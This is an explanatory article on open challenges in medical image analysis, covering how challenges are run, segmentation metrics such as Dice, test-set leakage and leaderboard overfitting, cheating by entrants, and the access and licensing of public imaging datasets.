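# Open challenges in medical image analysis as a way of comparing machine-learning systems

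## What an open challenge is and why medical imaging adopted it

An open challenge in medical image analysis is a competition, open to anyone, in which entrants run their computer systems on the same medical images. The organisers set a closing date, score all entries in the same way and usually publish a ranking. The systems do tasks such as outlining a liver on a CT scan, finding a tumour on a mammogram or aligning two scans of the same head. Most now use machine learning, meaning they learn the task from example images that come with the right answers.

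Before open challenges existed, a group with a new method tested it on its own images and published the score. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) write in *Is the winner really the best?*, a study of 150 challenges, that this made fair and direct comparison impossible. Suppose one group reports a score of 0.93 for outlining livers and another reports 0.89. The first group may have the better system, but it may also have had images of healthier livers, a newer scanner, or "correct" outlines made by touching up the system's own output, which raises its score. A reader cannot tell which explanation is right, because the two papers differ in both the system and the images.

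K. Price made the same complaint about computer vision in general in 1986, regretting "a dearth of good evaluations and comparisons" in an abstract reprinted in *Anything You Can Do, I Can Do Better (No You Can’t)…* (2009), a blog post that takes its title from Price's article. Price looked through about 42 papers, checking how large their datasets were and how clearly they stated the problem, and concluded that researchers should get hold of one another's systems to understand the limits of their own. This takes a lot of work, because each group has to get every rival's program running, and it has little reason to tune a rival's program as carefully as its own. In a challenge, each group instead receives the images and runs the system it knows best.

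### The parts of a challenge

The usual vocabulary comes from *BIAS*, a reporting guideline (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019), which defines a challenge as an open competition on a specific scientific problem in biomedical image analysis. One challenge may contain several tasks, each with its own results and usually its own ranking, and the teams may differ from task to task. *BIAS* gives the example of a challenge on outlining organs in CT images, with the liver as one task and the kidney as another. A case is the image or set of images for which a system must produce one result. It usually comes from one patient and may include several scans of that patient.

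Organisers divide the cases into a training set and a test set. Entrants build their systems using the training set, which comes with the answers. Organisers score the systems on the test set and normally keep its answers secret. The answers are reference annotations, such as a radiologist's outline of the liver or a pathologist's diagnosis. The guideline recommends this term over the common "ground truth" because an annotation only approximates a truth that nobody can observe directly. A system that matches the reference perfectly has reproduced the opinion of one expert or panel.

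A metric is a formula that turns a system's result into a number, usually by comparing it with the reference annotation. The leaderboard is the published list of entries in order of score or rank.

### From the call to the published result

A challenge begins with a call for participation, which sets out the tasks, the schedule and the rules of entry, such as whether a person may assist the system and whether teams may train on images from other sources. Some organisers also publish the full design in advance and record any later changes, a practice called challenge registration.

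The training phase then lasts several weeks or months. Organisers release the training cases with their reference annotations or, less often, keep the images on a platform to which teams send their programs. Many add a validation phase, in which a provisional leaderboard shows how well each system performs on new images, and teams may use the results for a last round of tuning.

Teams can enter the test phase in two ways. In result submission, they download the test images without the answers, run their systems themselves and send in the outputs. In algorithm submission, they send in a program, usually in a software container (a package that holds the program and everything it needs to run), and the organisers run it on images the teams never see. A contest can also take place on site, with teams working through fresh cases on the same day.

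The organisers then compute the metric for every test case, combine the values into a ranking and announce the winner, often at a conference workshop. A paper usually follows. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) examined 249 challenges in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* and found an associated publication for 66% of them. The median time from the opening of a challenge to its paper was 1.6 years. In 31% of the challenges, teams could still submit after the official end, so newcomers could keep using the contest to test their systems.

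### The Dice coefficient

Much of the field's work is segmentation, which means marking every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) that belongs to an organ or a lesion. One metric dominates there. Maier-Hein and colleagues found the Dice coefficient, which goes back to a 1945 paper by Lee Dice, in 92% of 383 segmentation tasks, and in every segmentation task of 2015. With $A$ for the region the system marked and $B$ for the expert's region, *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) gives it as

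$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

that is, twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sizes. It runs from 0, for regions that do not touch, to 1, for identical regions. Take a reference region of 100 voxels and a prediction of 80 voxels, of which 72 lie inside the reference. The Dice coefficient is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 144 / 180 = 0.80.

Different kinds of error can produce the same score. This system missed 28 voxels of the organ and wrongly added 8. Another system might mark 125 voxels, 90 of them correct, missing only 10 but adding 35. Its score is 180 / 225, again 0.80. The difference matters to a surgeon who must not leave tumour behind and to a radiotherapist who must spare healthy tissue. The formula also does not account for where the errors are, so a thin layer of errors around the whole organ can lower the score as much as one isolated cluster.

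The same error also lowers the Dice coefficient more for a small structure than for a large one. A system that misses one voxel of a four-voxel lesion scores 0.86, while one that misses a single voxel of a thousand-voxel organ scores 0.9995. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations on choosing metrics, therefore advises against the Dice coefficient where structures vary greatly in size, and recommends pairing it with a boundary-based metric where the position of the edge matters. It also notes that Dice is almost identical to intersection over union (IoU), which computer-vision researchers prefer and which divides the overlap by the area the two regions cover together. In the first example, IoU is 72 / 108, or 0.67. Because Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), the two measures rank systems in the same order for any one case, although the Dice score is higher.

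### Common tests in other fields

Researchers in text retrieval, the science behind search engines, had used common tests for a generation before medical imaging researchers did. Harman's *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* traces the practice to the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, which emphasized building test collections and using them to compare systems. The conference began in 1992. According to *About TREC*, published by the US standards institute NIST, the institute supplies documents and questions, participants run their own systems and return the top-ranked documents, and NIST pools these results and judges them for correctness. NIST also reports that retrieval systems became about twice as effective in the conference's first six years. The conference later extended the method to speech recordings and video.

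Artificial intelligence research came to the same arrangement through one of its funders, the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, DARPA had funded projects that promised general machine translation or vision but failed to deliver it, and it had no good way of telling whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what researchers now call the Common Task Framework. It replaced the broad goals with concrete problems, released data for building systems and measured performance on data the systems had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of such a benchmark: a defined problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. A medical challenge has all four, as well as a closing date.

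ImageCLEF, an evaluation campaign of the early 2000s, ran a contest in searching collections of medical images, and its organisers drew directly on the text-retrieval community's experience. By then, a group in Tennessee had already run its own blinded comparison.

### Two founding cases

The group worked on image registration, which aligns two scans so that each point in one corresponds to the same anatomical point in the other. For example, a neurosurgeon may want to see a tumour from an MR scan in its exact place on a CT scan. Registration programs align the scans after they are taken, using only the images, and it is hard to know whether the alignment is correct.

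*Comparison and evaluation of retrospective intermodality brain image registration techniques* (West, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 1997) tested methods for aligning a patient's CT, MR and PET scans against an unusually good reference. Surgeons at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had fixed markers to the skulls of patients awaiting neurosurgery, and the markers showed how each patient's scans fitted together. The Vanderbilt team removed every trace of the markers from the images, then sent the images over the internet to collaborators elsewhere, who ran their own registration methods and returned the resulting transformations before seeing the marker-based answers.

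To score an entry, the team picked a region of interest in the MR image, somewhere in the brain that a surgeon might care about, and took its centre, $c$. They used the marker-based registration to map $c$ to the corresponding point $c'$ in the CT or PET image, then used the entrant's registration to map $c'$ back to a point $c''$ in the MR image. The error is the distance between $c$ and $c''$ in millimetres, which is zero if the two registrations agree. The team repeated this for several regions and gave error statistics for each technique. They concluded that such methods could give satisfactory results much of the time, but that a person still had to check the output for large errors. Blinding made this conclusion more credible because participants could not adjust their methods to agree with the markers.

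Few later challenges have had a physical measurement to score against, and the contest that made the format popular in the field used outlines of livers instead. It was part of a workshop at the 2007 meeting of MICCAI, the field's main conference on medical image computing, and its website, SLIVER07, is still online. Sixteen teams took part, ten with fully automatic methods and six with methods that let a person guide the program. They built and tuned their systems on 20 CT scans with reference outlines, and could add private training scans. They then segmented 10 test scans and sent in the results. The organisers computed five error measures for each result and combined them into one score, scaled by how much human experts vary on the same task.

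Under this arrangement, teams had the test scans at home and could, in principle, spend weeks on them. So on 29 October 2007, at the workshop in Brisbane, most of the teams also took part in a live contest, with three hours to work on ten new scans. According to SLIVER07's *MICCAI 2007 Grand Challenge Results*, the four best entries all relied on some human guidance, and the leader scored 74.67. The best automatic system, from the Zuse Institute Berlin and the Charité hospital, came fifth with 68.03, and the last-placed entry scored 4.58. The sponsors had reserved their prizes for automatic systems, which don't need a radiologist's time, so the fifth-placed team won the first prize of $1,000.

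The organisers never released the ten live scans, so nobody could tune a system to them afterwards or measure a later system on them. Newcomers to the website work with the original test scans and can read descriptions of earlier entrants' methods beside the results.

### Growth since 2007

The 2007 workshop set off a steady rise in the number of challenges. Winning systems came to count as the state of the art, and researchers had to compare new methods against them. Maier-Hein and colleagues observe that performance on challenge data had come to affect whether papers were accepted and how careers progressed. Their count runs to the end of 2016, and that of Reinke and colleagues covers 2018 to 2023, so neither includes 2017.

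| | Maier-Hein and colleagues, to the end of 2016 | Reinke and colleagues, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 150 | 249 |
| Tasks | 549 | 458 |
| Median training cases per task | 15 | 288 |
| Median test cases per task | 20 | 102 |
| Segmentation, share of tasks | 70% | 39% |

By the end of the earlier period, researchers were running about 28 challenges a year, with an average of four tasks each. In the later period they ran about 41 a year, but most had a single task. If both teams counted in the same way, the number of challenges per year grew by about half while the number of tasks per year fell. The datasets grew severalfold. MICCAI hosted 48% of challenges in the earlier period and 66% in the later one.

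Professional societies also run challenges. The Radiological Society of North America reports in *AI Challenges Fuel Innovation Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) that thousands of people have entered its challenges over more than a decade. It counts the datasets and open-source programs that remain after each contest among the main benefits.

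## What a shared test set makes comparable

A challenge allows a fair comparison if every system is run on the same test cases, no entrant knows the reference annotations, one procedure scores every entry, and all entrants work under the same rules. A difference between two scores can then come only from the systems or from chance in which cases the organisers drew. Separately published results are hard to compare because their scores also depend on each team's choice of test images and scoring methods.

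Organisers can ensure that every system is tested on the same cases by using one test set. Keeping the answers secret and holding every team to the same rules takes more work, and organisers have often not done all of it.

### The same cases and the same scoring

Test cases differ in difficulty, so when two groups test on different images, part of the gap between their scores comes from the images. On a shared set, difficulty affects both systems' scores and largely cancels out when they are compared.

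A shared test set makes the comparison between two systems more precise when they tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose two systems each diagnose 80% of patients correctly in the long run. On 100 patients, chance typically moves a system's measured accuracy by about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$. If each system is tested on a different 100 patients, the typical gap between their measured accuracies is about 0.057, although they are equally good. If both are tested on the same 100 patients and mostly fail on the same ones, so that only 10 patients are diagnosed correctly by one system and incorrectly by the other, the typical gap falls to $\sqrt{0.10 / 100}$, or 0.032. If their errors were independent, sharing the patients would leave the gap at 0.057.

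Real entries tend to fail on the same items. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined the 50 leading entries to a contest in predicting the quality of photographs. They found the scores so strongly correlated that they concluded the systems were missing roughly the same items.

Scoring all entries the same way removes another source of difference, since two groups may compute a metric slightly differently under the same name. The reference annotations still favor systems that share the annotator's habits, such as drawing tight outlines. Entrants also need to know exactly how the metric is computed, but Maier-Hein and colleagues found information about the evaluation software for only 26% of tasks up to 2016. Under some ranking rules, an entrant can avoid part of the shared test by leaving out the hard cases.

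### Who holds the test images

Whether the test answers stay secret depends first on what the organisers release to entrants. Four arrangements are common, and they differ in what entrants can do with the test set before submitting.

| Arrangement | What entrants hold | Correcting outputs by hand | Training on the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public test set | Images and answers | Possible | Possible, with the answers |
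| Result submission | Images only | Possible | Possible, without the answers |
| On-site contest | Images only, for a few hours | Possible in the time available | Possible in the time available |
| Algorithm submission | Neither | Impossible | Impossible |

A fully public test set costs the organisers almost nothing after its release, and any reader can recompute any score, but entrants can also train on the answers. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained image and text classifiers directly on the test data, and every one reached between 98.9% and 100% accuracy on it.

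Their main experiment tested a milder practice, choosing a system's settings, such as how fast and how long it learns, by looking at test scores. They trained 36,000 model variants on five benchmarks. In each run they picked the best of 30 settings once by test score and once by the score on separate validation data. Picking by test score raised the reported accuracy on every benchmark, though often by less than the variation from other sources of randomness, such as how the data was split. The models' ranking hardly changed when all of them had this advantage.

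The comparison became unfair when only some models had the test answers, and organisers who publish the answers cannot find out which entrants looked at them. Fregonara and colleagues also cite Koleiev and colleagues (2026), who moved a single model into the top ranks of several leaderboards by deliberately tuning it on the test set.

When entrants submit results, they have the test images but not the reference annotations, so they cannot train on those annotations. But a team with a radiologist can outline the livers in the test images by hand and train on those outlines, or correct its program's worst errors before submitting. The organisers receive a file of outlines and cannot tell how the team produced it. Even without a radiologist, a team can adapt its system to the look of the test images, whereas a hospital's system has to work on future patients.

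Jiménez-del-Toro, Müller and colleagues, in *Cloud-based Evaluation of Anatomical Structure Segmentation and Landmark Detection Algorithms*, object that organisers who hand out the test images must trust participants not to train on them or introduce bias, "intended or unintended". They add that a laboratory with more powerful computers gains an advantage that can hide a method's limitations. Handing out the images is simple, though, because entrants run their systems on their own machines and organisers need only a way to send the data (some post hard drives for very large sets) and a program to score the results.

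An on-site contest, like the one at the 2007 liver workshop, cuts the time available for manual corrections from weeks to hours. Teams can still make them, and Jiménez-del-Toro and colleagues count live contests among those that depend on the participants' good faith. Teams also have to travel, the organisers can use only as many cases as fit into one sitting, and a slow system may not finish.

Jiménez-del-Toro and colleagues ran participants' programs where the data was stored. In VISCERAL, their series of contests in outlining organs and locating anatomical landmarks on CT and MR scans, each participant received a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a data centre. All the machines had the same processing power and memory. In the first round, participants had 28 annotated scans to work with and could install whatever software they needed. At the deadline they lost access to their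 machines, and the organisers ran the programs on 51 scans that no participant had seen. Nobody could retouch an outline or train on a test scan, and the confidential images stayed in one place. The organisers could also rerun an entry later under the same conditions.

Algorithm submission created work for both the organisers and the teams. The organisers prepared machine templates for five operating systems, wrote specifications, managed everyone's access and ran every program. Each team had to make its program run unattended on images it had never seen, and could not step in if the program had trouble with an unusual scan. The hardware also restricts which methods can enter. The first round offered four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and the organisers doubled both for the second. Because the submitted program has to read the test images, organisers must also make sure that it cannot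 copy them out, for example through its error messages or a network connection.

Earlier contests in other fields had already withheld test data and run entrants' code. Escalante and Kruchinina (2023), in *Academic Competitions*, name a 2003 contest in feature selection (choosing which measurements a model should use) as one of the oldest machine-learning competitions to withhold their test data. From 2015, a series of contests in automated machine learning added code submission and safeguards against cheating.

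Medical imaging challenges recently and quickly switched from result submission to algorithm or code submission. According to Reinke and colleagues, entrants submitted results in more than 70% of tasks each year until 2021, but algorithms or code in 75% of tasks in 2023. From 2018 to 2023 overall, the two were almost level, at 49% for algorithms or code and 46% for results. Most rankings from the earlier years therefore depend on trusting that entrants did not alter their outputs.

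### How scores leak the answers

Hiding the images does not cut entrants off from the answers completely, because each score carries some information about them. The simplest leak needs no bad intent. Suppose 20 entries, each truly right for 80% of patients, face the same 100 test patients, and suppose their errors are independent. Each measured accuracy varies around 0.80 by about 0.04. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top entry will show about

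$$0.80 + 1.87 \times 0.04 \approx 0.875$$

An exact calculation with whole numbers of patients gives 0.872. On 100 new patients, the same entry would score 0.80 on average. The calculation is the same whether 20 teams submit one entry each or one team submits 20 versions and keeps the best.

The excess shrinks when entries fail on the same patients, since their scores then rise and fall together. It also shrinks on larger test sets, and with 1,000 patients the top entry would score only about 0.824. Blum and Hardt prove more generally that, with $k$ entries and $n$ test cases, no method of estimating the best entry's score can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, even if the entrants fix all their entries in advance. The example is close to ordinary practice in medical imaging, where the median test set in recent years had 102 cases.

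An entrant who uses each score to design the next entry can do far more harm. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that does not require looking at any images. The attacker submits many sets of random answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether each patient has a tumour. Most score close to 50%. The attacker keeps the sets that score 50% or better and, for each patient, takes the majority answer among them.

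With 100 patients and 200 random sheets, the kept sheets are right about 54% of the time on average. The majority vote combines their small advantages and is right for nearly 80% of these patients, but it would be right for only half of new patients. The false gain from this attack grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, which rises much faster with the number of submissions than $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ does.

In 2017 Kaggle, a commercial platform for data-science competitions, ran a cervical-screening contest that scored entries on all 512 test images up to five times a day. According to *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017), an entrant could infer the answers from these scores.

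Organisers usually limit the number of submissions and round the scores. Kaggle also splits most test sets into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for every case without knowing which part it belongs to. During the contest they see only their score on the public part, and the private part decides the final ranking.

Keeping part of the test set private protects the final ranking as long as the organisers use that part only once. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, as an example of what can happen otherwise. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged that developers might have overfitted to them, making their systems better at those tasks without improving them on others.

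For older medical challenges, readers usually cannot tell how much entrants could have learned from evaluating their systems before the final submission. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that only 5% of tasks up to 2016 described how entrants could do this.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, a leaderboard that reveals less about the test set. The organisers choose a step size and compare each new entry's score with the best score they have shown that team so far. If the new score is better by more than one step, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise the old score stays. With a step of 0.02, a team whose entries score 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.84 sees 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.84. The team cannot tell that its second entry did slightly better than its first, or its third slightly worse, so it cannot tune its system to these small fluctuations.

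A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.02 at most 50 times, however many entries a team sends. This limits the number of different sequences of replies the leaderboard can give, and a large enough test set will be accurate for all of them at once. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, with $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, the error is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which grows very slowly with $k$.

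"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" reports two tests of its leaderboard method, the Ladder. In the first, the Ladder faced an attack that submitted random answers to 4,000 test questions and had been adapted to work against it. Its error stayed small, while the error of a Kaggle-style leaderboard grew with the number of submissions. The second test replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photograph contest with 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking almost matched the original, with a few entries in the top ten trading places. However, hardly any overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the Ladder had little to prevent.

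On test sets of ordinary medical size, the guarantee gives almost no assurance. With 100 cases and 100 submissions, the expression $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small test sets also make the Ladder less informative. Blum and Hardt offer a version that automatically sets the step to the typical chance difference between the new entry and the previous best. For two systems that differ in correctness on 10 of 100 patients, the step is about 0.03, so a team that had truly improved its system by two percentage points would usually see no change.

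Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, who work with the DREAM series of biomedical challenges, found in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) that a persistent attacker can defeat the Ladder on small test sets. In one simulation, they created 120 samples, each with 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome, and divided them into training, leaderboard and final sets of about 40 samples each.

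The attacker submits one model for each measurement, sees which one caused the last jump in the displayed score, and keeps that measurement. The attacker repeats the search, adding one measurement at a time. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4. A model that always predicts the average has an error of 1, and the attacker's model could be expected to have about the same error on the final set.

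The attack takes nearly 10,000 submissions, so a normal limit on entries would stop it. Such limits also keep honest teams from refining their systems, which is why Chaibub Neto and colleagues wanted to relax them. They proposed showing an average over repeated random resamplings of the leaderboard cases, which adds some noise and hides the small jumps the attacker relies on. They stress that data from clinical trials or large groups of patients are hard to collect again, so organisers cannot easily replace a test set that entrants have overfitted.

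The Ladder also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the number of test cases needed to keep the Ladder's error small grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

Leaderboards that show several scores create a further difficulty because many more entries can change what they display. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that report several criteria, such as performance on different tasks. Only a new record changes the display when there is one criterion, but when there are several, an entry can also change it by being the best under some weighting of the criteria, even if another entry is better overall.

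In the worst case, the size of the test set needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, each using thousands of submissions. When the leaderboard showed results for each task, the attacker came first on the reused test data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials on average. When it showed only one overall score, this happened in just under half of trials. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Medical challenges could run into it, since Maier-Hein and colleagues counted an average of three metrics per task.

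### How much harm reuse has done

Entrants seem to overfit the test set much less in contests where nobody deliberately attacks the leaderboard. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They compared each entry's score on the public part of the test set, which entrants could have tuned to, with its score on the private part, which entrants saw only after the contest. If entrants had overfitted, their public scores would have kept rising while their private scores stalled.

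In most contests, public and private scores rose together. In the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between them was usually within two percentage points in either direction. Roelofs and colleagues then looked separately at the top tenth of entries in the four largest contests, one of which had drawn more than 35,000 submissions. They did this because those entries had probably adapted most to the public part of the test set. They found noticeable differences in two of the four contests, of about one point each, and the public scores were too high in only one of those two.

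Five of the 34 contests showed larger differences. In one, the organisers had not divided the test cases at random. The other four had test sets with very few cases or very few people. One had only 90 public cases, two had private sets of 209 and 100 cases, and the last had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people.

Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers and tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. The typical medical challenge falls below that minimum. Even a large number of images may not help if they are slices from a few patients' scans. The study is good evidence that large test sets remain reliable after heavy use, but much weaker evidence that a leaderboard with 100 patients does.

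In a contest to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, the leaderboard gave entrants little information about how accurate their systems were. The contest used 86 of its 144 subjects for training, 30 for the public score and 28 for the private score. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) compares the entries' accuracy on the two test sets and reports large differences. Chance alone could explain much of this, because a system that is right 80% of the time would typically have scores about 10 percentage points apart on sets of 30 and 28 people. Tuning a system to a leaderboard of that size therefore mostly fits it to noise.

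Later evidence from Kaggle is broadly consistent with the 2019 study. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of 15 years of the platform, found that scores changed by an average of about 5–10% of the public leaderboard's range between the public and private parts of the test set. This figure includes chance differences as well as overfitting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reusing the test set.

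Researchers have also rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of everyday images, by following the original procedures. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports that accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11–14 points on the new ImageNet images, but the systems ranked in almost the same order. The researchers attribute most of the drop to differences between the old and new images rather than to years of tuning on the old ones.

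Reusing a test set does less harm than theory allows, for several possible reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that many developers follow the Ladder without knowing it, because they only check whether a new version is clearly better than their previous best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, cites a 2019 result that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers. This helps less in medical tasks where the only question is whether a patient has a disease.

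### Extra training data and inside knowledge

Two teams tested on the same hidden cases can still have trained on different data. If one used only the organisers' 300 scans and the other added 10,000 from its own hospital, the second may win because of its data, even if its method is no better. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that 85% of tasks up to 2016 had no instructions on whether entrants could add other public or private images.

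In *Why is the winner the best?*, Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2023) surveyed all 80 competitions held at two major conferences in 2021 and report that 24% of the challenges explicitly forbade external data. They also surveyed 249 teams before the teams knew their final places. Among those using deep learning (neural networks with many layers), only 9%, or about 20 teams, had added data to train their final entry. A quarter of these used private medical images for the same type of task.

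These figures exclude models that teams obtained already trained, and winners seem to have relied heavily on earlier training. In a separate survey of 38 winning entries, 55% reported pretraining on images from the same domain, and 61% on generic images, such as those in ImageNet. The winners considered the same-domain images much more important. If a ban on extra data does not mention pretrained models, it therefore misses one of the main ways outside images reach an entry.

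A challenge that bans extra training data compares how well methods learn from one set of images, while one that allows it compares everything a team can bring, including its access to patients' scans. A hospital choosing a product may care more about the second comparison, but a researcher choosing a method to build on needs the first. Without a rule, the ranking mixes the two, and readers cannot tell which entries used extra data.

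Organisers struggle to enforce a ban on outside training data. Having teams submit their algorithms does not solve this, because the programs have usually been trained already. If organisers train the systems on their own platform, they know which images they used, although a submitted program can still contain pretrained parts.

People with inside knowledge can give some teams a less obvious advantage. The *BIAS* guideline by Maier-Hein and colleagues asks organisers to state who had access to the test answers and when. It also advises that people who annotate the test cases should not annotate extra training data for only some of the teams, and notes that this has happened, intentionally or not. A team with this extra data could train its system to copy the annotators' habits, such as where they end a blurred outline, and so match the reference more closely without being better at finding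 the organ.

The organisers' colleagues may want to enter. The guideline's example rule lets them take part but excludes them from the prizes and the leaderboard. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that only 6% of tasks up to 2016 reported any policy on this.

### Deadlines and late entries

Because a challenge has a deadline, all entrants have the same weeks or months with the training images and can draw on the same published methods and software. None of them has seen the final ranking or read how the winner did it before submitting. Differences in score therefore reflect what teams could build in that period.

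Teams do not all have the same amount of time. Almost a third of the teams in the survey by Eisenmann and colleagues said they did not have enough development time, and most of those wanted a few more weeks. A deadline can thus favour a team whose system was nearly finished when the challenge opened over one with a better idea that took longer to develop.

The 31% of challenges that accept entries after the official end keep their rankings up to date. But a late entrant may have read the winners' papers, used software that did not exist at the deadline and had the test images for years. A system from 2024 may outscore one from 2019 because its team had a better idea or because the whole field had made five more years of progress.

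Late entries also increase the number of scores that organisers have reported on the same test set. Allouah and Duchi point out that even a hidden test set stops being independent of the systems once developers use earlier results to design them. Organisers can reduce the confusion by dating each entry on the leaderboard and listing late entries separately.

Organisers can also repeat the challenge with new test cases, so that entrants again face images nobody has tuned their systems to. This is fairly uncommon. Reinke and colleagues found that 71% of challenges were new and only 6% had reached a fifth edition or more. New cases make it harder to measure progress between editions, because a higher score may only mean that the new cases are easier. If entrants submit their algorithms, organisers can avoid this problem by keeping the old programs and running them on the new cases alongside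 the new entries.

### Cheating

Organisers of the 2021 competitions reported cheating in 4% of cases, according to Eisenmann and colleagues, which is probably about two competitions, since 54 organisers responded. Some entrants had used different accounts to submit an excessive number of similar methods, and others had tried to retrieve the test set from the submission platform. The organisers excluded these entrants from the competition, the ranking or the publication.

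Cheating may be more common than reported, because organisers can report only what they notice. Duplicate accounts and attempts to copy files can leave traces on a platform. Hand-corrected outlines are much harder to detect when teams submit only their finished results, as they still did for most tasks in 2021.

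## Public data repositories: access, licences and whom the images represent

Researchers go on using a challenge's images for years after the organisers have scored the entries. The training cases, and sometimes the test cases, stay on a website or in a public archive, where anyone can use them to build and test a new system. Late entrants send their results to the organisers, but researchers who publish later usually score their own systems. If they use the same files in the same way as earlier groups, readers can compare their scores with the earlier ones, even though their systems never entered the contest.

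This reuse is common but uneven. Sourget, Akkoç and colleagues (2024), in *[Citation needed] Data usage and citation practices in medical imaging conferences*, searched 4,835 papers from MICCAI and a smaller conference, MIDL, for 20 public medical datasets. Between 2013 and 2023 authors favoured a few of them, above all the brain-tumour scans of the BraTS challenge. CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, became very popular, while PadChest, another large chest X-ray collection released at the same time, hardly appears. The counts are rough because the team could search only the abstracts, not the full text, of 2,237 papers.

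A dataset's popularity is a poor guide to medical need. Sourget and colleagues point out that researchers still test new methods by having them outline the heart's chambers, although entrants in the latest contest were already highly accurate and companies sell software that does this. It can also be hard to find out which data a paper used. Heller and colleagues (2019) found in *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* that more than 20% of the papers using public data did not cite the dataset.

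### What a later comparison needs

Scores from two papers are comparable only if both groups tested on the same files and divided them into training and test cases in the same way. Later researchers must also be able to find the files at a working address, have legal permission to use them, and know enough about how the organisers made them to avoid mistakes. These needs overlap with the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), a widely used standard for scientific data. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) explains that under these principles data should have a permanent identifier, be retrievable by people and computers through standard methods, use shared formats, and come with a clear licence and good documentation.

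The Medical Segmentation Decathlon is a challenge with ten segmentation datasets. According to *A large annotated medical image dataset* (2019), each dataset comes with a file that lists every image by name, and its licence lets anyone redistribute or improve the data, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. *MONAI* (2022) describes an open-source toolkit for medical deep learning that can download the Decathlon data and divide them into training, validation and test cases. Two groups that use the toolkit with the same settings therefore work with the same files and split.

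The Decathlon's organisers released the test images without the reference segmentations, as challenge organisers often do. Later authors must send their results to the organisers or set aside some of the training cases as a test set. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024), a critique of how researchers validate segmentation methods, reports that authors often make their own splits, usually with so few test cases that the results are unstable. Some also report scores for only some of the organs in a dataset, without giving a reason. As a result, two papers can report results on the same dataset without having run the same test.

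Putting images of the same patients in both the training and test sets can raise a system's score more than improving the system might. *CTSCAN* (Ivchenko, 2026) showed this with chest CT scans of 89 patients, cut into 10,423 slices, on which a network had to mark signs of lung disease. The original code assigned individual slices to the training and test sets, so all 89 patients ended up in both, and the network reached a Dice coefficient of 0.67. When Ivchenko kept each patient's slices together, with 70 patients for training, 9 for validation and 10 for testing, the same network trained with the same settings reached only 0.21.

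Neighbouring slices of one scan look almost alike, so in the mixed split the network was tested on images very similar to those it had trained on. A second type of network fell from 0.71 to 0.25. Ten test patients are too few for a precise estimate, so the true figure for new patients could be well above or below 0.21. Even so, two researchers could use the same files and network and publish scores that differ by a factor of three, and a reader who saw only the scores would attribute the difference to the systems.

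### Access and licences

The most detailed evidence on whether challenge data meet these needs comes from Reinke and colleagues' study of challenges from 2018 to 2023, which covers 249 challenges with 458 tasks. (Its methods section gives 241 challenges.) Thirty observers took part, with two independently examining each challenge and a senior colleague settling disagreements. They worked from public sources, mostly challenge websites, papers and registered designs, so a gap in their records can mean that the organisers never wrote something down or that the observers could not find it.

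One study found that 81% of the datasets it examined were publicly available, at least in name. Users had to register for 38% and get the organisers' approval for 20%, and another 9% had other limits, such as access only from certain countries or during certain periods. Registration takes a few minutes, but approval requires a reply from the organisers. In 8% of the tasks with interpretable licensing information, a licence existed but the data were no longer available, for instance because the platform had closed.

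A licence gives others the data owner's permission to use the data. Many organisers choose a Creative Commons licence, which combines a few standard clauses. BY requires users to credit the source, NC forbids commercial use, ND forbids sharing altered versions, and SA requires anyone who shares an altered version to keep the same terms. Custom licences were the most common single type, at 29%, and users have to read each one separately.

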